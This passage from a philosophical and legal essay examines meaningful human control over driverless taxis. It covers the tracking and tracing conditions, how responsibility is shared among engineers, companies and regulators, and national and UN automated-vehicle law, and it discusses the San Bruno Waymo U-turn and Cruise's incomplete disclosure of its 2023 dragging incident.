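Premise 3 therefore needs revising. A system that tracks someone's reasons is under that person's control to the extent that she knows it does and could deliberately change its behaviour. The council meets this condition for speed because it knows that cars obey its limits and it can raise or lower them. It does not control how the taxis respond to cyclists if it has never had any say in that. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly propose that the responsibility people attribute to someone should match that person's ability and authority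 to control the system.

Public values often fail the test. Engineers might train a taxi on recordings of ordinary traffic, and it might learn to let buses pull out. The taxi would then follow a courtesy shared by thousands of drivers, but those drivers would be in Ruth's first position. Telling them about the recordings would give them knowledge but little power, since no single driver could change what the taxi learned and they have no organised way to change it together.

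The tracing condition doesn't put Ruth in control if an engineer at the company can meet it while Ruth remains unaware. The engineer can stop the copying, so she and the company have control. This may be enough to show that the fleet is under human control, but it doesn't show that the person whose reasons the fleet follows controls it.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as a way to uncover the human will behind a system, such as the will of its designers or legislators, and holds that the system's behaviour must stem from human intervention. Searching for that will would lead to the company in Ruth's case, and to both the council and the manufacturer in the case of the speed limit.

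### What moves people and what ought to move them

In this example, Ruth's reasons are what she thinks about driving, and she could be wrong. This is one reason Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, wants machines to track normative reasons rather than motivating ones.

The philosopher Donald Davidson influentially described a motivating reason as a belief and a desire that together cause an action and make sense of it. The dominant view of normative reasons is that they are facts. For example, a grandmother's illness is a reason for her grandson to visit her in hospital, whether or not he feels like going. In Veluwenkamp's example of a mistaken belief, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. People can also know all the facts and misjudge what those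 facts give them reason to do.

This distinction applies to both proximal and distal reasons. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, which is a proximal reason, or to get home early and do well at work the next day, which is a distal one. She can act on either thought and be mistaken about it.

Veluwenkamp objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count intentions, plans, goals, values and norms as reasons. He thinks that none of these is strictly a reason, and that they can conflict. People form intentions that don't serve their goals and make plans that they have good reason to abandon. Engineers therefore need to know which of these things a machine should track. For example, a taxi passenger may want to hurry because she believes that hospital visiting hours end at six, when they end at eight. A taxi that tracked her motivating reasons would hurry, while one that tracked her normative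 reasons would not need to.

He argues for normative reasons by returning to Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility gives the tracking condition much of its appeal. An addict who takes a drug acts on motivating reasons, because she wants the high and believes that the drug will bring it. Like the agoraphobic who cannot go out to help, she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop. Someone under hypnosis also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, the addict and the hypnotized person would both be in control of themselves, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory neither is.

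Some philosophers, known as reason internalists, object that a person's normative reasons always depend on that person's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions. On that view, it would still be a mistake for a machine to track actual motivations instead of idealised ones. Other internalists accept that a villain with no wish to be good has no reason to be good. In that case, Veluwenkamp says, his paper at least makes explicit what the theory of meaningful human control assumes about reasons.

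Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the commander guilty partly because she has her weapon under control. The weapon follows her motives, but it cannot respond to the strong reasons against her unlawful attack. On the normative reading, it therefore fails to track reasons, and something other than tracking has to explain why she is in control and guilty.

A statute's existence is often a good reason to obey it, because other road users rely on others obeying it. But on this reading, if a statute were so bad that nobody had good reason to obey it in some situation, a taxi that obeyed it there would fail the tracking condition.

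### Reasons that belong to everyone

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper turns the normative reading against the way many writers use the tracking condition. His argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell people who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in settling who is responsible.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

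He concludes that the theory, as its proponents have defended it, is incompatible with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is *agent-relative* if it refers back to the person who has it, and *agent-neutral* if it does not. If a man should visit a woman because she is *his* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If he should visit her only because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting anyone else would be equally worthwhile if it produced as much happiness. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise happiness, treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. Its opponents often hold that some are agent-relative. For example, each person may have a reason not to steal, even when one theft would prevent several by others.

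Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by recalling why people wanted meaningful human control. They worried about whether the right person is responsible for a harm and whether anyone can tell who that person is. Someone might define a drone as under control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Minimizing casualties is a worthy aim, but this definition doesn't help identify who is responsible when the drone kills somebody unjustly.

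For the second premise, he cites proponents of the theory. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who is or could be in control. Calvert and others wrote in 2018 that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it connects a person to a machine's conduct without any direct causal link.

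The third premise can be put in symbols. Let N(x) be the set of normative reasons that person x has in a situation. If all reasons are agent-neutral, then

N(operator) = N(designer) = N(regulator) = N(anyone else).

If normative reasons are the same for everyone, a car that tracks the operator's normative reasons tracks everyone else's equally, so tracking them cannot single out the operator as the person in control. Motivating reasons would not cause this problem, because they depend on each person's own beliefs and desires.

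A driverless taxi that brakes for a child shows why this matters for the substitution claim. The taxi responds to the risk that the child will be hurt. That risk is a reason for the child's parents, the manufacturer, the legislature and a stranger in another country who has never heard of the taxi. Under the unrepaired premise 3, the stranger would have some control over the taxi. Everyone has this reason, so the taxi's response to it doesn't show that any particular person is in control.

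Removing the operator makes the difficulty worse. A driver has many agent-relative reasons, such as getting to her own home or keeping a promise to her own mother. An empty taxi carries no one with such reasons, and the public values that are supposed to replace them are mostly things that anyone has reason to care about. The argument therefore has some force even for people who reject utilitarianism, as long as they accept that the most important reasons in traffic, such as preventing injuries, are agent-neutral.

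The shepherd is surely ruled out as the responsible person because he can do nothing about the taxi's brakes, while the manufacturer can. In that case, we can tell who is responsible by asking who can prevent the harm, and the fact that the taxi tracks the reason adds nothing.

Veluwenkamp offers three ways forward.

| Way forward | What it costs | What happens to the claim that tracking puts someone in control |
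|---|---|---|
| Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral | Gives up utilitarianism and many related theories | Survives where a reason belongs to a particular person |
| Track motivating reasons instead | Loses the support of theories of individual responsibility | Survives, but mistakes and prejudices count too |
| Let tracing alone settle who is responsible | Gives up one of the main uses of the tracking condition | Fails |

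He finds the last option most plausible. The tracking condition would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and the facts around it. The people identified through tracing would be in control of the system and responsible for what it does.

This option makes the substitution claim easier to defend in one respect, because nobody would have to prove that a society literally has reasons. The taxi could respond to good reasons whoever they belonged to, and losing the operator's reasons would not harm tracking as long as the taxi still responded to everything that mattered. But the option also weakens the claim, because society would gain no control from this. The taxi would be under human control only if some person understood it and accepted responsibility for it, so the argument would depend almost entirely on premise 4.

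### Whether a role makes a reason someone's own

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility. They consider software agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step supervision. In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her mail, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. She tells it in advance which considerations to respect, and revises them after seeing what it has done.

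Baum and colleagues accept Veluwenkamp's view that the agent should track normative reasons, but they argue that a role can make a reason someone's own. The head of the group has a reason to protect confidential work because she belongs to an institution that requires it, and a reason to make time for particular students because she supervises them. These considerations enter her instructions through her own positions, so Baum and colleagues call them agent-relative "by construction", even though anyone might agree that confidentiality and teaching are valuable. If her agent keeps turning down students because their requests arrive at short notice, it fails to track reasons that are hers.

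The reply fits ordinary driving well. Everyone has reason to want a child to be safe, but Baum and colleagues observe that a person has the duty to guard against collisions *as a driver*. A driverless taxi has no one in that role, so the substitution claim depends on whether someone else's role makes the child's safety their particular responsibility.

Baum and colleagues concede that their reply restricts the account to cases with a principal, meaning a person who delegates work to a system and whose role-based reasons the system tracks. They have in mind one person in an identifiable setting, and they say the account needs further work to cover institutions or several people who share oversight. They also require the person to actually do the job rather than only hold the title.

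Their criteria give different results for the people who might replace a taxi's operator.

| Candidate | Does a role make preventing crashes this candidate's business? | Do the taxis follow terms the candidate sets? | Does the candidate check the results and revise the terms? | Is it one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who grants permits | Yes | Yes, in general terms | If she receives and reads the records | Yes |
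| Transport minister | Yes, among many other duties | Mostly through officials | Rarely in person | Yes |
| Licensed company | Yes | Yes, in detail | It is well placed to | No |
| The public | Not in particular | Only through representatives | Not in any organised way | No |

The official fits reasonably well if she has real authority over the permits and uses it. Her terms may be general, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, so they give her control over that distance but not over everything the taxi does. If "the regulator" means an agency with hundreds of staff, Baum and colleagues do not claim to cover the case.

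The minister is one person with a relevant role, but she holds it mainly in name if she signed the first permit rules and has not looked at a report on the taxis since. The licensed company can set detailed terms, examine individual trips and send out new software, but it is an institution rather than one person. A head of safety at the company might fit better than any of the four candidates, provided she can change the software or take the taxis off the road.

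The public is the hardest principal to fit into Baum and colleagues' account, because a role distinguishes one person's duties from another's and the public includes everybody. Citizens do have roles as voters and road users, but these roles hardly give each citizen a duty to inspect a company's braking software. A society with an organised procedure for making decisions might count as a group agent, but Baum and colleagues have not extended their account to such a principal.

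Society's reasons can still influence the taxi's behavior through a person with a role, such as a head of safety. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a principal's instructions partly repeat constraints set by others, such as her employer's policies or a regulator's rules. A head of safety might set a minimum gap because the law requires it and the public worries about cyclists. Her reasons would also be society's, but she and anyone who could make her change the gap would control it.

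Appealing to roles probably does not fully answer Veluwenkamp. The danger to the child is still a reason for everyone, and the role adds a duty to do something about it. If two officials have set identical terms for the same kind of taxi, watching it drive will not show whose terms it follows. To find out, one would have to learn which official could change its behaviour by revising the terms. The reply therefore works to the extent that the person with the role also has the power and knowledge that Ruth lacked.

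### Risk in place of blame

So far, control has mattered mainly as a way to find a responsible person. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think this emphasis is a mistake. They develop their 2023 proposal to replace responsibility gaps with *control gaps*.

They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, although nobody can blame any human being for it. They then argue that such a case is impossible:

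1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.

The two halves of the definition therefore contradict each other. The argument depends on how closely the definition ties "fitting" to reasons for action. If a responsibility gap means only that a machine has caused harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible, the definition doesn't include the claim that blame is fitting, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other useful conceptions exist. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

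Their explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more persuasive. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, people overlook those who had *indirect control*. A drunk driver, for example, lacks direct control when she crashes but had indirect control while she was sober.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend this to cases where one person could have prevented what another person or a machine later did. They call designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators a machine's *enablers*, as opposed to its operators. A self-driving car has no operator, so nobody is directly responsible when it causes harm, but an engineer whose negligence led to the harm may be indirectly to blame.

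Other writers use "indirect control" differently. Firlej and Taeihagh, who study American policy, use it to mean how much trust people can place in a system's performance. They use "direct control" for how far the system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it. A taxi could rate highly on indirect control in this sense even if nobody had a chance to change how it drives. In *Human-controllable AI*, indirect control means influencing the world through a system that stands between a person and the outcome.

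The prevention version helps explain what tracking contributes to control. A council can prevent crashes by lowering a speed limit only if cars respond to the limit. If they didn't, the council would have no indirect control over their speed. Tracking makes the council's decisions effective, but the council also needs an opportunity to decide and some understanding of what its decision will do.

According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, an agent has a control gap if its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. They use "moral control" to mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its designers can make it behave as if it had the ability. How much moral control it needs depends on risk. A drunk driver exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, while a sober, careful driver who crashes because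 the sun is in her eyes does not, even if the result is just as bad.

In *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2024), Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke took this account to imply that a machine becomes acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they are not committed to this. People may forgive flaws that are part of being human, but a machine need not have the same flaws, so the standard for it can be higher.

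A control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. A driverless taxi that fails to recognise a school bus's stop signals has one even if no child is crossing. The enablers of such a machine have a duty to close these gaps, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the *duty of moral control*. Among the enablers, designers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine works, and regulators for whether and where people may use it. They can carry out the duty in four ways.

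| Way to close a control gap | How it works | For a taxi without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The machine comes to respond to moral reasons itself | Would require a machine that is a moral agent |
| Meaningful human control | Operators understand the machine and can correct it | No operator to do this |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent accidents or limit their effects | Available, for example as a lower top speed |
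| Social control | Rules restrict how and where the machine works | Available, for example as permits and limits on its area |

This list fits poorly with the substitution claim. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss meaningful human control as a method for semi-autonomous machines with operators, although they allow tracing to lead to an enabler. They treat legal restrictions separately, as a way to reduce a machine's risk and therefore how much control it needs. On their scheme, a driverless taxi that reliably follows the law may be acceptable without being under meaningful human control.

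The change of label may not matter to someone who cares mainly about safety. If control is about acceptable risk, a taxi without an operator has no control gap as long as its design and the rules around it keep the danger low enough. Nobody has to show that a society has a single set of reasons or that the taxi tracks them. The car that never goes above 20 km/h would do well by this standard on most streets, even though it doesn't respond to the speed limit.

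Society's reasons matter again when somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Suppose two taxi fleets drive the same distance. One injures four passengers and four cyclists, and the other injures one passenger and five cyclists. The second injures fewer people but is more dangerous for cyclists, who never chose to ride in its taxis. The definition of a control gap doesn't determine which fleet is better. A regulator could consult the public and set a standard, and engineers could then build to it. Society would then decide what the taxis must achieve, whether or not the taxis can detect and respond to its reasons on the road.

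The risk-based view also has trouble with a taxi fleet that drives very safely but that nobody can change, because its manufacturer locked the software and went out of business. On this view there seems to be no control gap today, because the risk is acceptable. Suppose that next year the council wants to close a street to cars so that children can play there, and the taxis keep using it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say that the gap opens when the street's use changes, because they hold that the appropriate level of control depends on context. They could also count the inability to correct the fleet as a risk from the start. That would be sensible, but it would make control depend again on the power to change a system's behaviour, which the council had over the speed limit and has lost over this fleet.

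## Who answers for a system that nobody operates

The taxis whose manufacturer went out of business could keep obeying much of the law, and if they read the council's register, they would follow new speed limits too. But the engineers have moved to other jobs, nobody receives the cars' crash records, and no one at the council knows how the software recognises a pedestrian. So no one both understands the taxis and expects to answer for what they do.

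A system's response to the law doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system. A car could respond perfectly to every change in the traffic code after everyone who knew how it worked had retired. The argument for substitution therefore needs premise 4, that someone who isn't operating the system can meet the tracing condition.

A retired engineer is not enough, even though the condition accepts a person in the system's "design history" and she once understood the taxis and her responsibility for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to prevent harm, and she can no longer do that. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) likewise calls for tracing to people who can exert control over the system and who carry moral responsibility for its actions. So a candidate has to understand the system, recognise her responsibility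 for it, and be able to change what it does.

Calvert describes how designers, regulators and society can control a car from far away by "distal updating", which means changing its software or the rules in response to how it has behaved. An engineer who can send out new software within days of a near miss has some control of this kind, but only if reports of near misses reach her.

### Four people who might answer for a crash

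In the summary of their joint report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022), which advise on law reform, worry that a developer may not test enough situations involving wheelchairs. Suppose this happens, and a driverless taxi turning into a side street at dusk hits a woman in a wheelchair because its software wrongly classified the chair as a parked bicycle.

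*The engineer* who trained the software to recognise pedestrians had seen this mistake in tests. She understood the weakness better than anyone, but she may not have known how much room the taxi leaves a parked bicycle, because another team worked on that. She may also have thought that deciding when the cars were ready was somebody else's job, and in many companies she would be right. She could report the problem but not delay the software's release.

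When the Law Commissions proposed criminal liability for directors and similar officers, several developers objected that prosecutors would pursue the wrong people, because the person who knows most about safety may be a technical lead or an engineering specialist. Tracing can fail in an ordinary company for the same reason, since the directors who have authority may lack the engineers' knowledge.

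*The company* has both. Its staff know about the weakness, its managers can delay the software, and its lawyers know that a court may hold the company to account. But the company still doesn't meet the tracing condition, which requires at least one human being to have both.

That requirement is open to dispute. Philip Pettit, whose theory of group agents allows companies to have views of their own, argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a company can be fit to be held responsible in addition to its members. He thought that holding only the members responsible may leave part of the responsibility for a group's harm unassigned. This is a plausible account of blame after the crash, but it helps less with prevention, because a company notices a danger only when somebody in it does. If every team assumes that another is dealing with wheelchairs, the taxi may fail to stop for one even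 though the company is willing to accept blame.

The safety officer is the most promising candidate to answer for the taxis. Suppose she sees every team's test results, can keep the fleet in its depot, and knows that she will have to answer for letting it out. She needs to know that the taxis are bad at recognising wheelchairs at dusk and what might happen as a result, but she doesn't need to follow the code line by line.

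She could still fail on any of the three points. If the teams send her only average scores, the results for thousands of ordinary pedestrians may hide those for wheelchairs. If her job description says she merely advises, she may think the decision belongs to the chief executive, and she may be right if the chief executive can overrule her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system will let them do their duty. A safety officer has at least as good a claim as a user to a system she can inspect.

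The licensing official is responsible for public safety and can take the taxis off the road even if the chief executive disagrees. But she has difficulty understanding the taxis, since most of what she knows about them comes from the company's documents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a procedure requiring military commanders to assess an autonomous weapon doesn't make them capable of assessing it. Similarly, giving the official a thick file and two weeks to read it doesn't make her capable of assessing the taxis.

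If the file contained the wheelchair results and the licensing official approved the taxis without reading them, she bears some responsibility. If the company left the results out, she can reasonably say she did not know, unless she should have asked. So a licensing official can meet the tracing condition, but only with a good deal of help from the company she is supposed to check.

### The problem of many hands

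In a 1980 paper on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. A driverless taxi involves even more people, in more organisations, including sensor suppliers, map-makers, testers, managers and the officials who issue permits.

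Part of the problem is that knowledge and responsibility end up with different people. Let U(x) mean that person x understands what the taxi can do, and R(x) that x recognises that others may hold x to account for it. The tracing condition requires that

- there is a person x such that U(x) and R(x).

A company may have only this:

- there is a person x such that U(x), and there is a person y such that R(y).

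Some people can understand a system while others accept responsibility for it, without any one person doing both. That was the problem with the weapon whose programmers knew its limits while its commanders accepted responsibility for it. This can happen through specialisation alone, without anyone being careless, if the engineers concentrate on the software and the chief executive accepts responsibility for a product that she doesn't understand.

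Power can also be divided among several people. Suppose a board of five decides by majority whether to release new software. All five have seen the wheelchair results, know that they will have to answer for the decision, and vote in favour. Each can truthfully say that if she had voted against the release, it would still have passed by four votes to one. The board could have prevented the crash, but no member could have done so by changing only her own vote.

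It would be absurd to conclude that none of them is responsible, since each could have tried to persuade the others and each supported a release that she knew to be dangerous. Tracing draws on Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain is based on how a person's decision-making would respond in other circumstances. The test doesn't require that she could have brought those circumstances about. A board member who responded to reasons and voted for the release can therefore be responsible for her part in it, even though she would have been outvoted if she had opposed it.

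The arrangement is still a poor way to prevent crashes, because each member can tell herself that her vote makes no difference. The company could give one member, such as the safety officer, a veto. She could then stop the release on her own, so she could not excuse herself by pointing to the other four votes. But the company might use her as a scapegoat, blaming her for everything even though it gave her time to examine very little. A veto helps only if she also gets the information and staff to use it well.

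### Paying for harm and answering for it

A company can be legally liable for a crash even if nobody in it is morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They add that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

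Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the Law Commissions explain, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself compensates the victim directly, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. This would help the woman in the wheelchair considerably, because she wouldn't have to spend years finding out which engineer knew what. But the insurer may know nothing about how the taxi recognises wheelchairs, so its payment doesn't show that anyone does.

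*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop where eleven experts from universities, industry and government discussed these problems. They distinguished nominal liability, where a rule simply names an accountable party, from real responsibility, and warned that a problem may persist if the rule names the wrong party. The group was small, and the paper says that its authors don't necessarily share the participants' opinions. The warning is still plausible, because a company that pays for every crash may treat the payments as a running cost and leave the software as it is.

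The Law Commissions didn't want to copy the penalties for human drivers. A human driver who stops in a box junction may get a £130 fine. They recommended that a company whose car did the same should not be fined automatically. A regulator would first find out what went wrong, then choose a response, from an informal warning to withdrawing the car's authorisation. The aim is to learn from mistakes through a "no-blame safety culture".

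People who fear punishment for every error have a reason to hide what they know. The Law Commissions would still impose personal liability for such concealment. They recommend a *duty of candour*, under which a company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. A company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

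Most senior managers would be liable only if they knew about the offence or deliberately ignored it. The rule is stricter for the *nominated person*, a senior member of the company who signs the safety case (the documented argument that the car is safe). She must take steps to make sure the information is correct and complete. If it isn't, she has to prove that she took proper care, because she knows far more than prosecutors do about what happened inside the company.

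The offence becomes more serious if the concealed information related to an increased risk of some type of incident, and an incident of that type then caused death or serious injury. The Law Commissions imagine a company that suppresses two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, in which a car's sensors worked badly at night. If the same problem later makes the car hit a tree in the dark and kills the people inside, the more serious offence applies even though neither test involved a tree, but it would not apply to a death in daylight.

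The nominated person comes close to meeting the tracing condition. She can't honestly sign the safety case without understanding what the car can do, and the threat of prosecution gives her a strong reason to take her responsibility seriously. But she answers only for the truth of the safety case, so if it states plainly that the taxis are bad at recognising wheelchairs at dusk and the regulator authorises them anyway, she has done her legal duty. Responsibility for the danger then lies with the official who accepted it and with whoever at the company decided to run the taxis at dusk.

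### What the law puts in the driver's place

Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The countries that belong to the convention have since added Article 34bis, which took effect in July 2022. The text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). While a vehicle is using an automated driving system, the law treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied if the system complies with

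- domestic technical regulations and any applicable international ones; and
- domestic legislation governing its operation.

The article neither makes the software a driver nor gives the driver's duties to anyone else. According to an explanatory note circulated by the Finnish government (2021), the requirement is "deemed" satisfied so that countries can allow automated driving on conditions acceptable to them. The article's effect stops at each country's border, so a taxi that meets French rules but not German ones would have no driver, even in this fictional sense, once it crossed into Germany. Britain had not accepted the amendment by October 2021, although the UK government (2021) said in a memorandum that it would join the other countries in doing so.

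Each country therefore has to decide what, if anything, a car needs in place of a driver. Germany has the most demanding answer. Since July 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required every car with an autonomous driving function to have a *technical supervisor*, who must be a human being, not an organisation. The supervisor must be able to switch off the autonomous function while the car is on the road and to approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. If a fallen tree blocks its lane, for example, the car may suggest a way round, which the supervisor must assess before allowing. The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the car's condition and contact the passengers if it makes an emergency stop.

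She doesn't have to watch the car continuously, so she is closer to a remote assistant than to an operator. She can answer for a manoeuvre she approved, but she can hardly answer for the crash with the wheelchair, because the taxi classified the wheelchair as a bicycle with high confidence and nothing triggered a request to her. Germany also places duties on the manufacturer and on the car's keeper, usually its owner, and someone among them would have to meet the tracing condition for mistakes like this.

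Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which largely follows the Law Commissions' recommendations, places responsibility mainly on organisations. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the *user-in-charge*. She must be fit and qualified to drive in case the car asks her to take over, but until it does, she cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light.

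A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. The law instead requires a licensed operator, but this "operator" is a company that need not direct or watch any particular car. The Law Commissions expect the company's staff to respond when a car breaks down, crashes or meets a problem it can't handle. They warn that a company must have enough staff for days when many cars need help at once. In 2021, flash floods, queues at petrol stations and protests on motorways would have caused such days.

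The Act also requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads to become safer overall. The Law Commissions called the acceptable level of risk "essentially a political question". Some people they consulted would have accepted cars only slightly safer than human drivers, while others wanted a large improvement. Groups representing cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders insisted that their members should not face greater risks than they do now. A minister who settles such a dispute sets a public standard for the cars to follow, but doesn't come to understand any of them by doing so.

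Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it needed further regulations before it could work. As of June 2025, the government planned to start small pilots of driverless taxis and buses in spring 2026 and to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

California addresses the narrower problem of what police can do when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has allowed officers to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer, so no individual has to accept it the way a driver accepts a ticket. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants and suspends permits for driverless cars.

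The most ambitious rules come from a United Nations forum on vehicle standards, which in June 2026 approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice on identical rules because they belong to two international agreements with different members.

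The version under the older 1958 agreement was not yet in force in December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

Its main duties fall on manufacturers, who must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the cars must record safety data and make it available for oversight. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach probably suits software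 that changes every few weeks better than a single test would, but it also makes officials depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them.

The rules are less clear about people who help remotely. According to a submission on GlobalAutoRegs, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What takes the driver's place | Does it require a natural person? |
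|---|---|---|---|
| Article 34bis, Vienna Convention | In force since July 2022 | A system that meets domestic rules | No, but a country may |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force since July 2021 | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor | Yes, someone who can switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full effect planned for late 2027 | Authorised entity and, if there is no user-in-charge, a licensed company | Only where the car needs a user-in-charge, who must be able to take over |
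| California's AB 1777 | Notices since July 2026 | Manufacturer, which receives the notice | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Manufacturer | Its main duties fall on an organisation |

Of these laws, only Germany's requires a human with powers over a particular driverless taxi while it is on the road. Under the others, a company may have someone who meets the tracing condition, but it could comply with most of their terms without such a person. British law would come closer to requiring one if the nominated person had to answer for the decision to put the cars on the road as well as for the paperwork.

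### The U-turn in San Bruno

In late September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They signalled to it and it pulled over. Nobody was inside to receive a ticket, so the police told Waymo what had happened and let the car go. The department joked on social media that its ticket books had no box for a robot.

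The taxi had broken one rule, but it then obeyed another by responding to the officers' signal, as a human driver should. The UN rules will also require this. A British proposal for guidance on those rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says a system must be able to follow instructions, including those to pull over, give way and move out of the way. It also lets manufacturers meet the requirement by other means, such as letting the officer drive the car.

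The tracing condition could have been met without a ticket if someone at Waymo understood why the car made the U-turn and accepted that it was her job to prevent another. Equally, ticketing a passenger who knew nothing about the software would have accomplished nothing. California's law has since provided a legal recipient for tickets, but the tracing condition requires a person who understands the system.

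A notice to the manufacturer could achieve more than a ticket because it may lead to an update for the whole fleet. But a driver who gets a ticket knows whose mistake it was, while a notice may go to a legal department that files it with hundreds of others. Whether it reaches someone who can correct the software depends on how the company works, which a police officer at the roadside can't see.

### What Cruise left out

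On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as a car ordinarily should after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had not recognised that a person was under the car.

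Cruise's staff met officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the taxi's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the DMV the whole video.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct. In a report published in January 2024, the firm concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that internet problems had disrupted some of the showings and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. It also found that more than a hundred employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV.

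This is an unusually clear case of the problem of many hands. Many people at the company knew what had happened, and many of them were senior, but nobody saw it as their own job to make sure that the officials understood it. The duty of candour would have given somebody that job. A nominated person would have found it hard to claim due diligence after relying on a video and an unreliable internet connection.

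The sanctions came from several authorities:

- On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver on board.
- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, approved a penalty of $112,500.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, for leaving the dragging out of crash reports.
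- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deal that postponed prosecution.

The financial penalties come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed nine executives in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

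The DMV therefore had a great deal of power over Cruise, and used it within eleven days of receiving the full footage. Before the footage arrived, an official deciding whether the taxis should stay on the road might have thought that one of them had braked hard for a woman whom another car had thrown in front of it. Leaving the permits in place would have been reasonable on those facts. The official had the authority to stop the fleet and was responsible for deciding whether to, but didn't know about the behaviour that made it dangerous.

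The same weakness affects a regulator's control over any fleet it cannot observe itself. San Bruno's officers saw the U-turn, and school buses in Austin carry cameras, but a regulator usually learns what a driverless car did from the company that runs it. Recorders like those the UN rules require could reduce this dependence, but only if officials can read the data directly instead of relying on the parts the manufacturer chooses to send.

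## The objection that a human must be present when the system acts

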